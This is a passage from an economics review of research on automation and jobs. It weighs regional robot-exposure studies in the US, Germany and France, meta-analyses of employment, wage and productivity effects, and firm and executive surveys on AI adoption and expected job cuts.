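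### Who bears the loss

Displaced workers compete for tasks that other people do. Welders who lose work may apply for assembly jobs, which lowers pay there and leads some assemblers to apply for warehouse jobs. Restrepo represents these chains with a propagation matrix, a table in which each entry shows how much lower demand for one group of workers reduces the wages of another, directly or through groups in between. Welders bear most of the wage loss themselves if they can do little except weld, but share it with many other groups if they can move easily to other work.

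In a hypothetical economy with two equally large groups of workers, machines take over a tenth of the first group's tasks at the usual cost saving of 30 per cent. In Restrepo's model, the whole productivity gain goes to wages if markets are competitive and firms can get all the capital they want at a constant cost. Automation makes a twentieth of all labour's tasks 30 per cent cheaper, so average wages rise by 1.5 per cent.

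If workers can move freely between tasks, wages rise by 1.5 per cent in both groups. If they cannot move at all, wages fall by about 3.5 per cent in the displaced group and rise by about 6.5 per cent in the other. This assumes a task substitution of 0.5, and that 1 per cent higher wages bring 0.5 per cent more people into work. Employment changes in the same direction as wages. The machine and the average wage gain are the same in both cases. Fan's finding that automation and AI affect occupations with similar skills suggests that workers in real labour markets do not move freely between tasks.

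Few Americans move to another region when local work disappears, so workers in a region with many robots bear most of the displacement, while people everywhere can buy the goods that robots make cheaper. Comparing regions can therefore reveal displacement that comparing firms would miss.

### One more robot per thousand American workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries, as in the earlier example of the town with car plants, but replaced the raw increase in robots with each industry's penetration:

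penetration = increase in robots per thousand workers − (growth of output × robots per thousand workers at the start).

The subtraction removes robots that an industry would have bought to keep pace with its growth. If an industry goes from 5 robots per thousand workers to 15 while its output grows by 40 per cent, its penetration is 8 rather than 10. The adjustment changes little because most industries had few robots in 1993.

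For their instrument, they used robot penetration in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. They combined this with each zone's mix of industries in 1970, long before robots could have influenced it.

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to a zone with no exposure. If 60 per cent of people have a job, a thousand workers correspond to about 1,670 people, and 0.39 per cent of them is about six jobs per robot. Exposed zones had not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990. (In an earlier version, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 per cent for wages, so different figures are in circulation.)

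Restrepo attributes two or three of the six jobs to manufacturing. The study also found losses in construction, shops and personal services, where local customers had less to spend. About three quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force instead of looking for another job, and more people claimed retirement and disability benefits. Some people may have moved away, but the estimates of migration are imprecise and only about a quarter as large as the fall in employment.

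The estimated national loss is smaller, at about 0.2 points of the employment rate, 0.42 per cent of wages and 3.3 jobs per robot. The local figure is larger because it compares zones with one that has no robots, and that zone benefits from robots elsewhere. Its residents buy cheaper goods, receive part of the profits of firms that use robots, and spend some of the gain on local services. On these figures, the benefit raises the employment rate by nearly 0.2 points in every zone. A zone with average exposure is therefore 0.39 points behind a zone with none, but only 0.2 points below where it would have been if no zone had robots.

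The estimate of this shared benefit comes from a model of how zones trade and who receives the income from capital. Wage income fell in exposed zones, but other income did not change significantly. This supports the idea that part of the gain goes elsewhere, perhaps to owners of the automating firms who live in other places. The model leaves out new tasks that firms might create when labour becomes cheaper, so the national loss could be even smaller. Even without those tasks, a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, at one robot per thousand workers, is about a third of 1 per cent of employment over the whole period.

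### German regions

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used almost the same method for 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Its exposure formula omits the adjustment for output growth, and its data come from social security records, which follow individual workers. Robots spread much further in Germany, where the average region gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers.

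In the preferred estimates, each additional robot removed 1.7 manufacturing jobs from a region and added 2.0 jobs in other sectors. (The earlier *German Robots*, by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, put the manufacturing loss at two.) The net gain of 0.3 jobs is indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a loss of six jobs per robot. Almost nine tenths of the jobs added outside manufacturing were in business services, such as IT, cleaning or security for other companies.

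Part of this shift may come from existing jobs being counted in a different sector. If a car maker replaces its own cleaners with a contractor, manufacturing loses jobs and business services gain them, even if the same people do the same cleaning. Dauth and colleagues think automation could conceivably speed up such outsourcing, but they cannot separate outsourced jobs from new ones in their main estimates.

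Factory workers in exposed regions were more likely to stay at their plant than those elsewhere. About three quarters of this effect came from people who moved to a different occupation at the same plant, usually one with less routine work. Workers who had to leave their plant or industry lost earnings, although average earnings hardly changed. Young people who had not yet started work in 1994 account for just over half of the net loss in manufacturing and for most of the gain in services. They started their careers outside manufacturing rather than losing factory jobs. Young workers in exposed regions also became more likely to have a university degree and less likely to have completed an apprenticeship.

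### France and comparisons across countries

Aghion and colleagues repeated the analysis for French employment zones, using robot data for 1994 to 2014. Without other controls, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, more than three times the American figure. When they added each zone's share of manufacturing, the estimate became much smaller and lost statistical significance. This suggests that much of the original estimate reflected the general decline of manufacturing areas, which would have lost jobs even without robots.

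Some other combinations of controls again produce significant losses in the French data. When Aghion and colleagues control for local employment in the car, rubber and food industries, which had 74 per cent of French robots in 2014, the estimated losses stay large but become too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the evidence points towards job losses but depends on the choice of controls. In the American study, by contrast, controls for the makeup of local manufacturing hardly changed the estimate.

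| | United States | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of employment data | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 | 1990–2014 |
| Manufacturing jobs per robot | −2 to −3 | −1.7 | not given |
| All jobs in the region per robot | −6 | +0.3 | −10 |
| Effect on total employment after controls for manufacturing | Negative and significant | Not significant | Depends on the other controls |

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 developed countries. According to Restrepo, an industry that goes from no robots to the level found in carmaking roughly doubles or nearly triples its value added per worker, and its average wages rise by about 10 per cent. Aghion and colleagues report that prices and low-skilled workers' share of employment fell, but that there was no effect on total employment.

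"No effect" here means that no effect was detectable in the data. Restrepo points to tables in the study's appendix where employment in the most robot-intensive industries falls by roughly 20 to 40 per cent relative to industries without robots. The margins of error are so wide that the true effect could be zero or a very large loss. Workers who left these industries may also have found jobs in others, so even a precise figure would not show what happened to national employment.

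### The weight of carmaking

All these studies take their robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that surveys robot suppliers. Its figures for each country cover only broad industries, 19 in the American study and 25 in the German one. A region's exposure is a weighted average of these industry figures, so hundreds of regions provide much less independent information than the same number of unrelated regions would. For example, two car-making towns at opposite ends of a country will often have a bad year at the same time, for reasons unrelated to robots.

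In the United States, the car industry's share of local employment explains 67 per cent of the differences in exposure between zones, and the industry accounts for 50 to 90 per cent of the weight in the main estimates. The job losses could therefore reflect other problems in car towns, such as foreign competition.

Acemoglu and Restrepo respond by estimating the effects of car-industry robots and other robots separately. One more car-industry robot per thousand workers reduces the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points, and one more robot in any other industry reduces it by 0.37. The difference between the two is not statistically significant, but the effect of robots outside the car industry is significant on its own. The estimated loss also grows when they drop the ten most exposed zones, which include Detroit. These results are good evidence against the claim that carmaking alone produces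 the effect. They still acknowledge that the large weight on one industry makes their estimates sensitive to other shocks in car regions.

The finding that German regions made up for their manufacturing job losses depends on one industry, carmaking. The regions most exposed to robots are Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. Robots in carmaking and in other industries reduced manufacturing employment by similar amounts, but the gains in service employment came from the robots in carmaking.

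Dauth and colleagues also report standard errors that allow for shared shocks among regions with similar industries, even distant ones. This nearly doubles the uncertainty about the manufacturing loss, and neither that loss nor the gain in services is then statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The evidence against a large fall in total employment is therefore stronger than the evidence for these two changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates allow for shared shocks within a state, but not between car-making towns in different states.

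Aghion and colleagues add that a car plant in one region may have far more robots than a car plant in another, a difference the exposure formula does not account for. The United States has no public data on robots by region to check this, so Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at integrators, the companies that install and program robots, and found more of them in more exposed zones. This shows that exposure is related to actual robot use, but not that the formula accurately estimates robot use in each zone.

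### Why American and German regions might differ

Most of the difference between robots' effects on local employment in the United States and Germany arises outside manufacturing. Restrepo considers the manufacturing job losses per robot comparable, although Dauth and colleagues describe the German loss as about half the American one. In the rest of the local economy, American regions lost three or four jobs per robot, while German regions gained two.

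Restrepo suggests, only as a plausible interpretation, that Germany's productivity gains are larger and stay closer to where the robots are used, perhaps because exposed regions are home to robot makers and integrators. Germany does export more than six times as much robotics equipment per worker as the United States, and integrators' services make up about two thirds of the cost of a robot. But exposed American zones have integrators too, and France exports three to four times as much robotics equipment per worker as the United States, yet its regional estimates show no similar gain. Robot makers also belong to manufacturing, so their growth would not explain new jobs in services.

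Dauth and colleagues emphasise the car industry's exports. A car maker that sells worldwide can gain many customers when its costs fall, and it then buys more from local service firms. This fits their finding that the gains in services came from car-industry robots. The export explanation is the best-supported one for the German gains, but it relies on a few regions, and nobody has measured how much of the extra service work came from exports.

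German regions adjusted as young people moved into services, but this move only partly explains why the regions could adjust, because employers first had to create the service jobs. Flexible young workers may have made those jobs easier to fill, as with the young women who became typists when American cities automated their telephone exchanges. But young people were also entering the labour market in the United States in these years, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries.

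Strong unions may have limited job losses from robots. In German regions where union membership was above the median, one more robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.26 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent where it was below. Workers in the strongly unionised regions were also more likely to keep their jobs. However, the difference in job losses is well within the margin of error, and Dauth and colleagues warn that these regions may differ in other ways.

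Job protection could also matter outside the factory. German plants did not lay off workers en masse when they adopted robots, so workers kept their incomes and continued to spend them locally. This could explain why German shops and restaurants avoided the losses that American ones had. It cannot explain the growth of business services, which sell to firms, so job protection and car exports may each account for part of the difference between the two countries.

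Other evidence suggests that the contrast is not simply between Europe and America. Aghion and colleagues cite a regional study of six European countries that found three to four jobs lost per robot, and another of 14 European countries in which robot use was associated with higher total employment. American regions have also made up for displacement, though with an earlier technology. Leah Boustan and co-authors studied computer-controlled machine tools in the United States between 1970 and 2000. According to Restrepo, exposed zones lost metalworking jobs, but other local manufacturers added enough jobs to leave total manufacturing employment no lower.

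## What reviews and meta-analyses of the literature find

Results on automation and jobs vary as widely as those for American and German regions, so anyone can support a claim by picking the right study. Reviewing the whole literature should prevent this selective citation, but reviewers use different methods and reach different conclusions.

### How reviewers combine studies

In a narrative review, an expert chooses the studies and weighs them by judgement, so another expert could weigh the same studies differently. For the review *The composite link between technological change and employment*, Mondolo (2022) searched a database of journals, several series of working papers and the reference lists of the articles found there. The review describes six ways jobs lost to new technology may come back, from building the machines to selling new products, and concludes that theory cannot predict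 whether the jobs regained will outnumber those lost.

A systematic review sets its search terms and rules for including studies in advance, and records the same information about each study. A meta-analysis summarizes the estimates of many studies statistically, usually by averaging them. Researchers often add a meta-regression, which treats each published estimate as one observation and tests whether estimates vary with features of the study, such as its country or method.

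All reviews are vulnerable to publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish some results than others. Suppose that robots have no effect on employment and 100 teams study them. By chance, about five teams will find a statistically significant effect, roughly half of them job gains and half job losses. If journals publish only the significant losses, readers will see two or three studies, all reporting that robots reduce employment.

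A meta-analysis can look for traces of such selection, because an estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. A precise study with a standard error of 0.01 can publish an effect of −0.02, but an imprecise one with a standard error of 0.10 needs −0.20. If journals favour significant losses, imprecise studies will therefore report larger losses than precise ones. The usual test fits the line

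estimate = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × standard error.

A *β*₁ different from zero suggests publication bias, and *β*₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would be expected to find.

Correcting for publication bias has changed conclusions before, in research on minimum wages. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found severe bias towards publishing estimates of job losses, and little or no effect on employment once the bias was removed. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) applied a different correction to about a thousand estimates from 37 studies and still found a small but significant job loss. A corrected average therefore depends on assumptions about how journals select results.

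### Two expert surveys of the same firms

The surveys by Aghion and colleagues and by Restrepo are narrative reviews that rely on many of the same studies of firms in France, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands. Aghion and colleagues conclude that automation creates jobs both at the firms that adopt it and in French manufacturing industries. Restrepo concludes that the evidence supports the displacement effect.

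Although their conclusions differ, both reviews report that firms that adopt automation usually hire more people than similar firms that do not. Both also state that this does not establish what happens to employment in the whole economy.

Their clearest factual disagreement is about the labour share. Aghion and colleagues write that most of the firm studies found no decline, and count the Spanish study by Koch and colleagues and the Danish one by Humlum among these. Restrepo reports a decline of 6.5 percentage points in the Spanish study and 10 per cent in the Danish one. He appears to be right about both. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, also describe the Spanish study as finding a lower labour share. At the adopting firms in the Danish study, sales rose by 20 per cent and the wage bill by 8 per cent, so wages fell by a tenth as a share of sales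 (1.08 / 1.20 = 0.90).

A falling labour share suggests that a firm has replaced workers with machines, not just grown. Most studies of firms that adopt robots find that the firms grow and their labour share falls, but Aghion and colleagues' survey reports no detectable change in labour share at French firms that invested in equipment.

The disagreement about interpretation is partly over what the displacement theory predicts. In a table in their survey, Aghion and colleagues attribute to Acemoglu and Restrepo the prediction that automating firms will cut employment. If the theory does predict this, employment growth at these firms is evidence against it. But in Restrepo's version, firms that adopt automation can grow, so he does not count their growth as evidence against the theory.

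Restrepo gives more weight to studies of workers. In one, Guido Matias Cortes found that Americans who held routine jobs in 1980 lost 17 per cent of their income over the next 20 years, relative to other workers. In another, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by age, sex, education, race and birthplace. They found that losing 10 per cent of its tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 lowered a group's wages by 15 per cent and its employment rate by 4.4 percentage points, relative to other groups. They inferred these task losses from changes in industries' labour shares and from who held routine jobs, rather than observing machines take over the work.

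These results are strong evidence that the harms of automation fall on particular workers. But like the comparisons of firms, they are relative, so they do not show whether total employment rose or fell. Restrepo's argument that automation displaces workers and Aghion and colleagues' argument that firms adopting it grow can both be correct.

Both surveys also assess their authors' own research. Aghion and colleagues devote a long section to their French studies, and Restrepo co-wrote several of the papers he relies on. They are open about this, but neither survey gives an explicit rule that readers could use to check how much weight each study receives.

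### Counting studies for and against

In *Technology and jobs*, Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2021) systematically reviewed 127 studies of developed countries, published between 1988 and 2021. The studies cover computers, robots, innovation, productivity growth and other measures of technology. The reviewers recorded whether each study supported a replacement (displacement) effect, a reinstatement effect or a real-income effect, in which lower prices and higher incomes raise demand.

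Somewhat more studies supported the two job-creating effects than the replacement effect. Hötte and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms more than offset the job losses from technology, though they are cautious about claiming a net gain in jobs. They also find that low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers have done badly. New products mostly created jobs, while the evidence on new production processes was inconclusive.

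A count of studies cannot support the claim that losses are more than offset, because it ignores the size of the effects. If three studies find a gain of 1 per cent and two find a loss of 10 per cent, most of the studies find gains but the average effect is a loss of 3.4 per cent. The rules for counting are also loose. A shift in employment from one occupation to another can count as support for replacement, and higher demand for a single group of workers is enough to support reinstatement. A factory that dismisses ten welders and hires two technicians could therefore count as support for both replacement and reinstatement.

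A later version, *Technology and jobs* (2022), reports positive effects in 29 per cent of the 75 studies that examine net employment and negative effects in 18 per cent. It also suggests that any publication bias would be about equal for all the effects, since each has a similar amount of support. This argument is fairly weak, because the number of published results does not show how many of each kind went unpublished.

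### Meta-analyses of robots

Several teams have averaged the estimates from different studies. Guarascio and colleagues covered employment and wages. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider's *Robots and wages* (2025) and Logchies, Coupé and Reed (2024) covered only wages, and Schneider's *Do robots boost productivity?* (2025) covered productivity.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Sample | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
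| Guarascio and colleagues | Employment | 33 studies, 644 estimates | Close to zero |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Wages | 19 studies, 195 estimates | Close to zero |
| Jurkat and colleagues | Wages | 55 papers, 2,468 estimates | Close to zero |
| Logchies and colleagues | Wages | 52 studies, 2,586 estimates | No clear sizeable effect |
| Schneider | Productivity | 85 studies, 1,849 estimates | Small gain at most |

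The original studies measure different things, such as jobs per robot or the percentage growth of a firm. To combine them, Guarascio and colleagues convert every estimate into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely robots and employment move together after allowing for the study's other variables:

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*).

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* is roughly the number of observations. An estimate with a *t* of −2 becomes a correlation of −0.10 in a study with 400 observations and −0.01 in one with 40,000.

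The average correlation between robots and employment is close to zero, at −0.02. It remains close to zero, between −0.004 and 0.007, under three methods that correct for publication bias by relying on the most precise estimates. The standard test finds no significant sign of publication bias for employment, so the evidence that journals have favoured findings of job losses is weak.

Estimates in the meta-regression differ widely between countries. Those from developed countries are about 0.07 higher than those from emerging ones, but American estimates are 0.17 lower than those from other developed countries outside the European Union. The net figure for the United States is therefore about −0.10, or −0.05 when more precise estimates are given more weight. For the European Union it is about −0.01. Most studies cover one country, so these gaps may partly reflect other differences between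 the studies.

Estimates also depend on the method. Simple regressions give correlations about 0.08 higher than instrumental variables and other methods do, as one would expect if firms buy robots when they are already growing. In some versions of the analysis, long-run estimates are more negative than short-run ones, contrary to the idea that job losses come first and recovery later. The level of analysis explains surprisingly little. Studies of individual workers report better outcomes, but the final model for employment does not retain the distinction between firms, industries and regions. The effect of level may be hard to separate from the effects of country and method, because researchers in different countries have studied different levels.

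The published version of *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) reports worse outcomes in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. In the 2024 version, only the US result concerns employment. The other two concern wages, so they are not evidence that workers in manufacturing or middle-skilled occupations lost jobs.

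Even the wage results for these groups are doubtful. Jurkat and colleagues used almost three times as many studies and found no economically significant wage effect for any group of workers, group of countries or level of analysis. Differences in the countries studied, control variables, level of analysis and form of the equation explained much of the variation between estimates.

The two teams also disagree about bias in the research on wages. Guarascio and colleagues find a bias towards negative results, while Jurkat and colleagues find little bias overall but a bias towards negative results in research on the United States. A similar bias in research on employment would exaggerate American job losses, but nobody has shown that it exists.

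The three average wage effects are all near zero, but the meta-analyses must share many of their original studies, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The wage results still help in judging labour demand, because if robots had sharply reduced demand but employers had kept their staff on lower pay, the loss would appear in wages and not in employment.

### Small productivity gains and the scale effect

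Schneider finds that robots have raised productivity only slightly, if at all, and that the published literature is strongly biased towards gains. This holds for every measure of productivity in his sample. He also finds signs of diminishing returns, as one would expect if firms automate the most profitable tasks first. Schneider works for the VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, whose members would presumably have preferred a different result. He states that the views are his own.

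Estimates of how robots affect labour productivity can depend heavily on which industries are included. In one influential estimate, Graetz and Michaels calculated that labour productivity in 17 countries would have been 5.1 per cent lower without robots. Schneider reports that the effect halved when Bekhtiar and co-authors repeated the analysis using only manufacturing and mining, where most robots are.

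Small productivity gains weaken the scale effect because they let firms cut prices only slightly, and prices may fall even less than costs. Schneider cites a study by Stiebale and co-authors in which robots raised profit margins at firms that were already highly profitable.

Schneider's result is also evidence against large-scale displacement of workers by robots. Replacing workers with machines raises output per worker even if it hardly lowers costs, so large-scale displacement should clearly raise labour productivity. The small effect on productivity suggests that both displacement and cost savings have been modest, at least on average.

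### Why zero on average does not mean harmless

The averages are evidence against the claim that robots have destroyed jobs on a large scale almost everywhere. If that were true, most of the estimates would be clearly negative, but they fall on both sides of zero. This does not show that robots have done little harm, or even that their effects were small.

A partial correlation measures how well robots predict employment, not how many jobs they add or remove. Suppose that 1 per cent of firms adopt robots, that adoption cuts their employment by 10 per cent, and that employment growth has a standard deviation of 30 per cent across firms. The correlation is then about −0.03 (−0.10 × √(0.01 × 0.99) / 0.30). Guarascio and colleagues count a correlation of 0.3 as a small effect, so they would call this one negligible, even though the adopting firms lost a tenth of their jobs. The 10 per cent growth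 that several studies found at robot adopters could also appear as a correlation near zero.

Pooling estimates from different levels of analysis also distorts the average. In the earlier example of an industry with 1,000 jobs, adopters grew by 10 per cent and other firms shrank by 5 per cent. The simple average is a gain of 2.5 per cent, but the industry lost 0.5 per cent of its jobs. A meta-analysis that includes many studies of adopters and few of their competitors will be biased towards gains for this reason alone.

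Averaging results across studies also cannot recover effects that the original studies don't measure, such as a gain or loss common to all the firms or regions they compare.

An average effect on employment doesn't show what happened to particular workers. When American cities introduced dial telephones, many older operators moved to worse jobs or stopped working, but a meta-analysis of total employment in those cities would have found little effect.

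### From robots to AI

Asia Times' *If the robots didn't take your job, AI probably won't either* extends the wage findings of Logchies and colleagues from robots to AI, but the findings do not support its headline. They concern the average effect on wages, not the number of jobs, and industrial robots do a much narrower range of tasks than AI. Guarascio and colleagues excluded studies of AI, and they warn that robots may also become more disruptive.

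Reviews of AI have less evidence on employment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* found productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains may be smaller in jobs where tasks depend on one another.

Publication bias may inflate the reported gains from AI help. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI that updates itself as new papers appear, found in October 2026 that smaller experiments report larger gains. But a second test, which estimates how many experiments are missing from the published record, found none missing. Small experiments might report larger gains because they use different tasks, so the pattern alone does not prove that researchers withheld weak results.

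On employment, the 2025 review reports that demand on online freelance platforms fell by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. It also reports weaker demand for novices in the United States, but effects of less than 1 per cent in Denmark. The Danish evidence has since become less clear, because Bonin and colleagues found that small firms that adopted AI grew more slowly than before.

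According to the review, most of the papers examine how AI removes or changes existing jobs, and few examine job creation. The reviewers knew of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. Averaging the papers' results would therefore give a poor estimate of AI's net effect on employment, even if every paper were correct.

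## What firms themselves report and expect

Payroll records can show that a firm's employment fell after it adopted a technology, but not why the firm adopted it or whom it plans to hire next year. Managers can answer these questions in surveys, as they did in the US Annual Business Survey for 2016 to 2018. Hubmer and Restrepo based their model of large and small firms on its results. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reported that about 30 per cent of American workers were at firms that used advanced technology, such as robots or specialised software, to automate tasks.

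That figure includes everyone at such a firm. If a supermarket chain with 10,000 employees automates its invoices, all 10,000 count towards the 30 per cent, even if only a dozen handled invoices. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect on firms' total employment was small and, if anything, slightly positive.

### Why firms adopt a technology

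A later edition of the survey (Census Bureau, 2025) asked firms why they had adopted each of five technologies between 2020 and 2022, and let them give several reasons. Among firms with robots, 50.8 per cent wanted to automate tasks that people did, and 41.8 per cent wanted better or more reliable products. The most common reason for adopting AI was to improve processes, given by 45.8 per cent of adopters.

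These answers are useful because company accounts do not record why a firm bought a machine. Only half of the firms with robots mentioned automation, which is odd because robots mostly do work that people would otherwise do. Some firms had probably replaced old robots with new ones, which is investment at the intensive margin. Others may not have wanted to describe a purchase as a way to replace staff.

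Most adopters reported no change in their number of workers. Among firms with robots, 9.5 per cent reported an increase and 8.1 per cent a decrease, a difference that is not statistically significant. For the other technologies, including AI, increases were more common than decreases.

To answer such a question correctly, a manager has to know how many people the firm would have employed without the technology. A growing firm that hires five people instead of the ten it would otherwise have needed may well report an increase, even though the technology reduced its labour demand. Managers' answers also leave out business stealing.

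### Shares of firms, users and workers

The Census Bureau also asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whose results it publishes every two weeks. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to additional questions from the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 per cent of those asked. The paper's percentages are shares of different groups.

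| Result | Percentage | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI in a business function | 18% | All firms with employees |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | Workers |
| Workers use AI for work tasks | 23% | All firms with employees |
| Firm uses AI only to augment tasks | 66% | Firms that use AI |
| AI has replaced only a small number of tasks | 71% | Firms that have replaced tasks with AI |
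| Employment fell because of AI | 2% | Probably firms that use AI |

The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the last figure as a share of "firms", without specifying whether that means all firms or only those that use AI. If it means firms that use AI, about 0.4 per cent of all American firms have cut jobs because of it (0.18 × 0.02). If it means all firms, about one in nine AI users has done so (2 / 18). The first reading is more likely, because the figure appears in a sentence about AI users and the previous round of the survey also reported it as a share of AI users.

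In that round, from December 2023 to February 2024, 2.6 per cent of AI-using firms reported a fall in employment because of AI and 2.8 per cent reported a rise. About 27 per cent had used AI for tasks previously done by workers, but most of these firms had replaced only a small number of tasks.

In the same round, 6.1 per cent of firms that expected to use AI in the next six months expected it to reduce their employment, more than twice the share that had just reported a reduction. Two years later, the share reporting a reduction was still only about 2 per cent. This is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts, although the comparison is imperfect because the Census Bureau had changed its questions on AI use and many more firms had started using AI, some perhaps only lightly.

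A share of firms also counts small and large firms equally. According to TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but account for 56.2 per cent of employment. If every firm that cut jobs were that large, 0.4 per cent of firms could employ about a quarter of all workers. In the 2023–24 round, however, weighting by employment lowered the share reporting a decrease from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent, so job cuts in that round were not concentrated at large firms.

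Large firms' answers may be less reliable, because one respondent at a company with thousands of employees can't easily know what all of them use AI for. Bonney and colleagues found that 8 per cent of AI-using firms did not know whether AI had taken over any of their workers' tasks, but the figure rose to 37 per cent when firms were weighted by employment.

How a firm uses AI seems to matter more for its headcount than whether its workers use it. In the 2026 results, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report a fall in employment. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors, workers' own use of AI had no significant link with job cuts. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that employment changes only after a firm reassigns tasks.

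Estimates of how many firms use AI also vary widely. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census figure of 18 per cent with 78 per cent in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The Atlanta figure is weighted by employment, but weighting the Census figure the same way raises it only to 32 per cent. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the questions and in who answers them.

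### What executives expect

The Atlanta survey is the American part of a study of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026, *Firm Data on AI*) asked them what AI had done at their own firms and what they expected it to do. Central banks run three of the four surveys, which helps to recruit real executives. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

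More than 90 per cent of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years. Only 69 per cent of firms used AI, so some of these executives were at firms without it. If the 90 per cent is a share of all firms, up to 14 per cent of AI users could have seen an effect (10 / 69).

The same executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 per cent over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. They also expected output to rise by 0.8 per cent and productivity by 1.4 per cent. Productivity here means sales per employee, so about half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people. In the single-firm formula, the scale effect they expected is too small to offset displacement.

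Executives at large firms expected bigger job cuts from AI than those at small firms. Executives in hotels and restaurants, and in wholesale and retail, also expected relatively large cuts. But the largest productivity gains were expected in information and communications and in administrative support. If both forecasts are right, the industries that gain most from AI will not be the ones that cut the most jobs, perhaps because their firms can sell more.

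Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed American employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. Executives know more about hiring plans, but employees may know more about how much of their work AI can do. Some of the gap of 1.2 percentage points between the two forecasts may also reflect differences between countries, because the employees were in one country and the executives in four. Neither forecast includes jobs at firms that do not exist yet, and the executives were not asked how higher incomes across the economy would affect employment.

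The executives' expectations have since become less negative. In a larger survey round in the summer of 2026, nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries predicted that AI would have little net effect on employment over the next three years. More than 40 per cent of firms expected AI to raise or lower their own employment, but the expected gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In a separate survey of 734 American finance executives, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between large and small firms. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7 per cent in 2026, while smaller firms expected slight growth. These expectations imply a loss of about 500,000 jobs across the whole economy, or less than 0.4 per cent. Executives expected the share of employment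 in routine clerical work to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms. Small firms expected to add most of the new technical jobs.

About three quarters of the expected losses were in finance and high-skill services, not in hotels and shops as in the four-country survey. The two studies cover different countries and group industries differently, but their disagreement still makes their sector forecasts less convincing. They agree about firm size, but Danish survey answers linked to payroll records showed an employment shortfall at small firms that had adopted AI and none at large ones. Executives at small firms may not have foreseen how they would respond to AI, or Danish firms may differ from American ones.

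Baslandze and colleagues found that executives' earlier forecasts of sales, prices, input costs and wages were close to what later happened at their firms. This does not show that executives can predict how AI will affect employment, because that requires separating its effect from everything else. They seem to find this hard even for the recent past. On average they reported that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only about 0.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because revenue takes time to catch up with real improvements, but executives may also have overestimated them.

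### An experiment with German managers

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, ran an experiment at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026 to test whether the kind of task affects managers' plans. An ordinary survey cannot show this, because firms with different tasks also differ in other ways. The firms were in manufacturing or the information economy, which includes software, media and services such as tax advice. Each had at least five employees, and half had no more than 38.

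All the managers read that their company needed extra capacity in the long term for work that entry-level employees typically do. For a randomly chosen half of the firms contacted, the work was standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. For the other half, the work required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, as in preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

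Managers' average rating was 3.2 for standardised tasks, slightly above the middle of the scale. After adjusting for differences between the firms, the rating for complex tasks was 0.54 points lower, which put it slightly below the middle. Managers also considered it more important for a person to check AI's work on complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points, because the rating for standardised tasks was already 4.3.

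Rost and Stephany wanted to distinguish between several reasons why firms might hire fewer juniors. Their result supports the view that juniors are at risk because they often do standardised work. If firms needed fewer juniors because AI made all of them more productive, the complexity of the tasks should not have mattered. However, the result is about what managers intend to do. The managers did not have to consider wages, the cost of installing AI or the quality of applicants, and they may have had different AI tools in mind.

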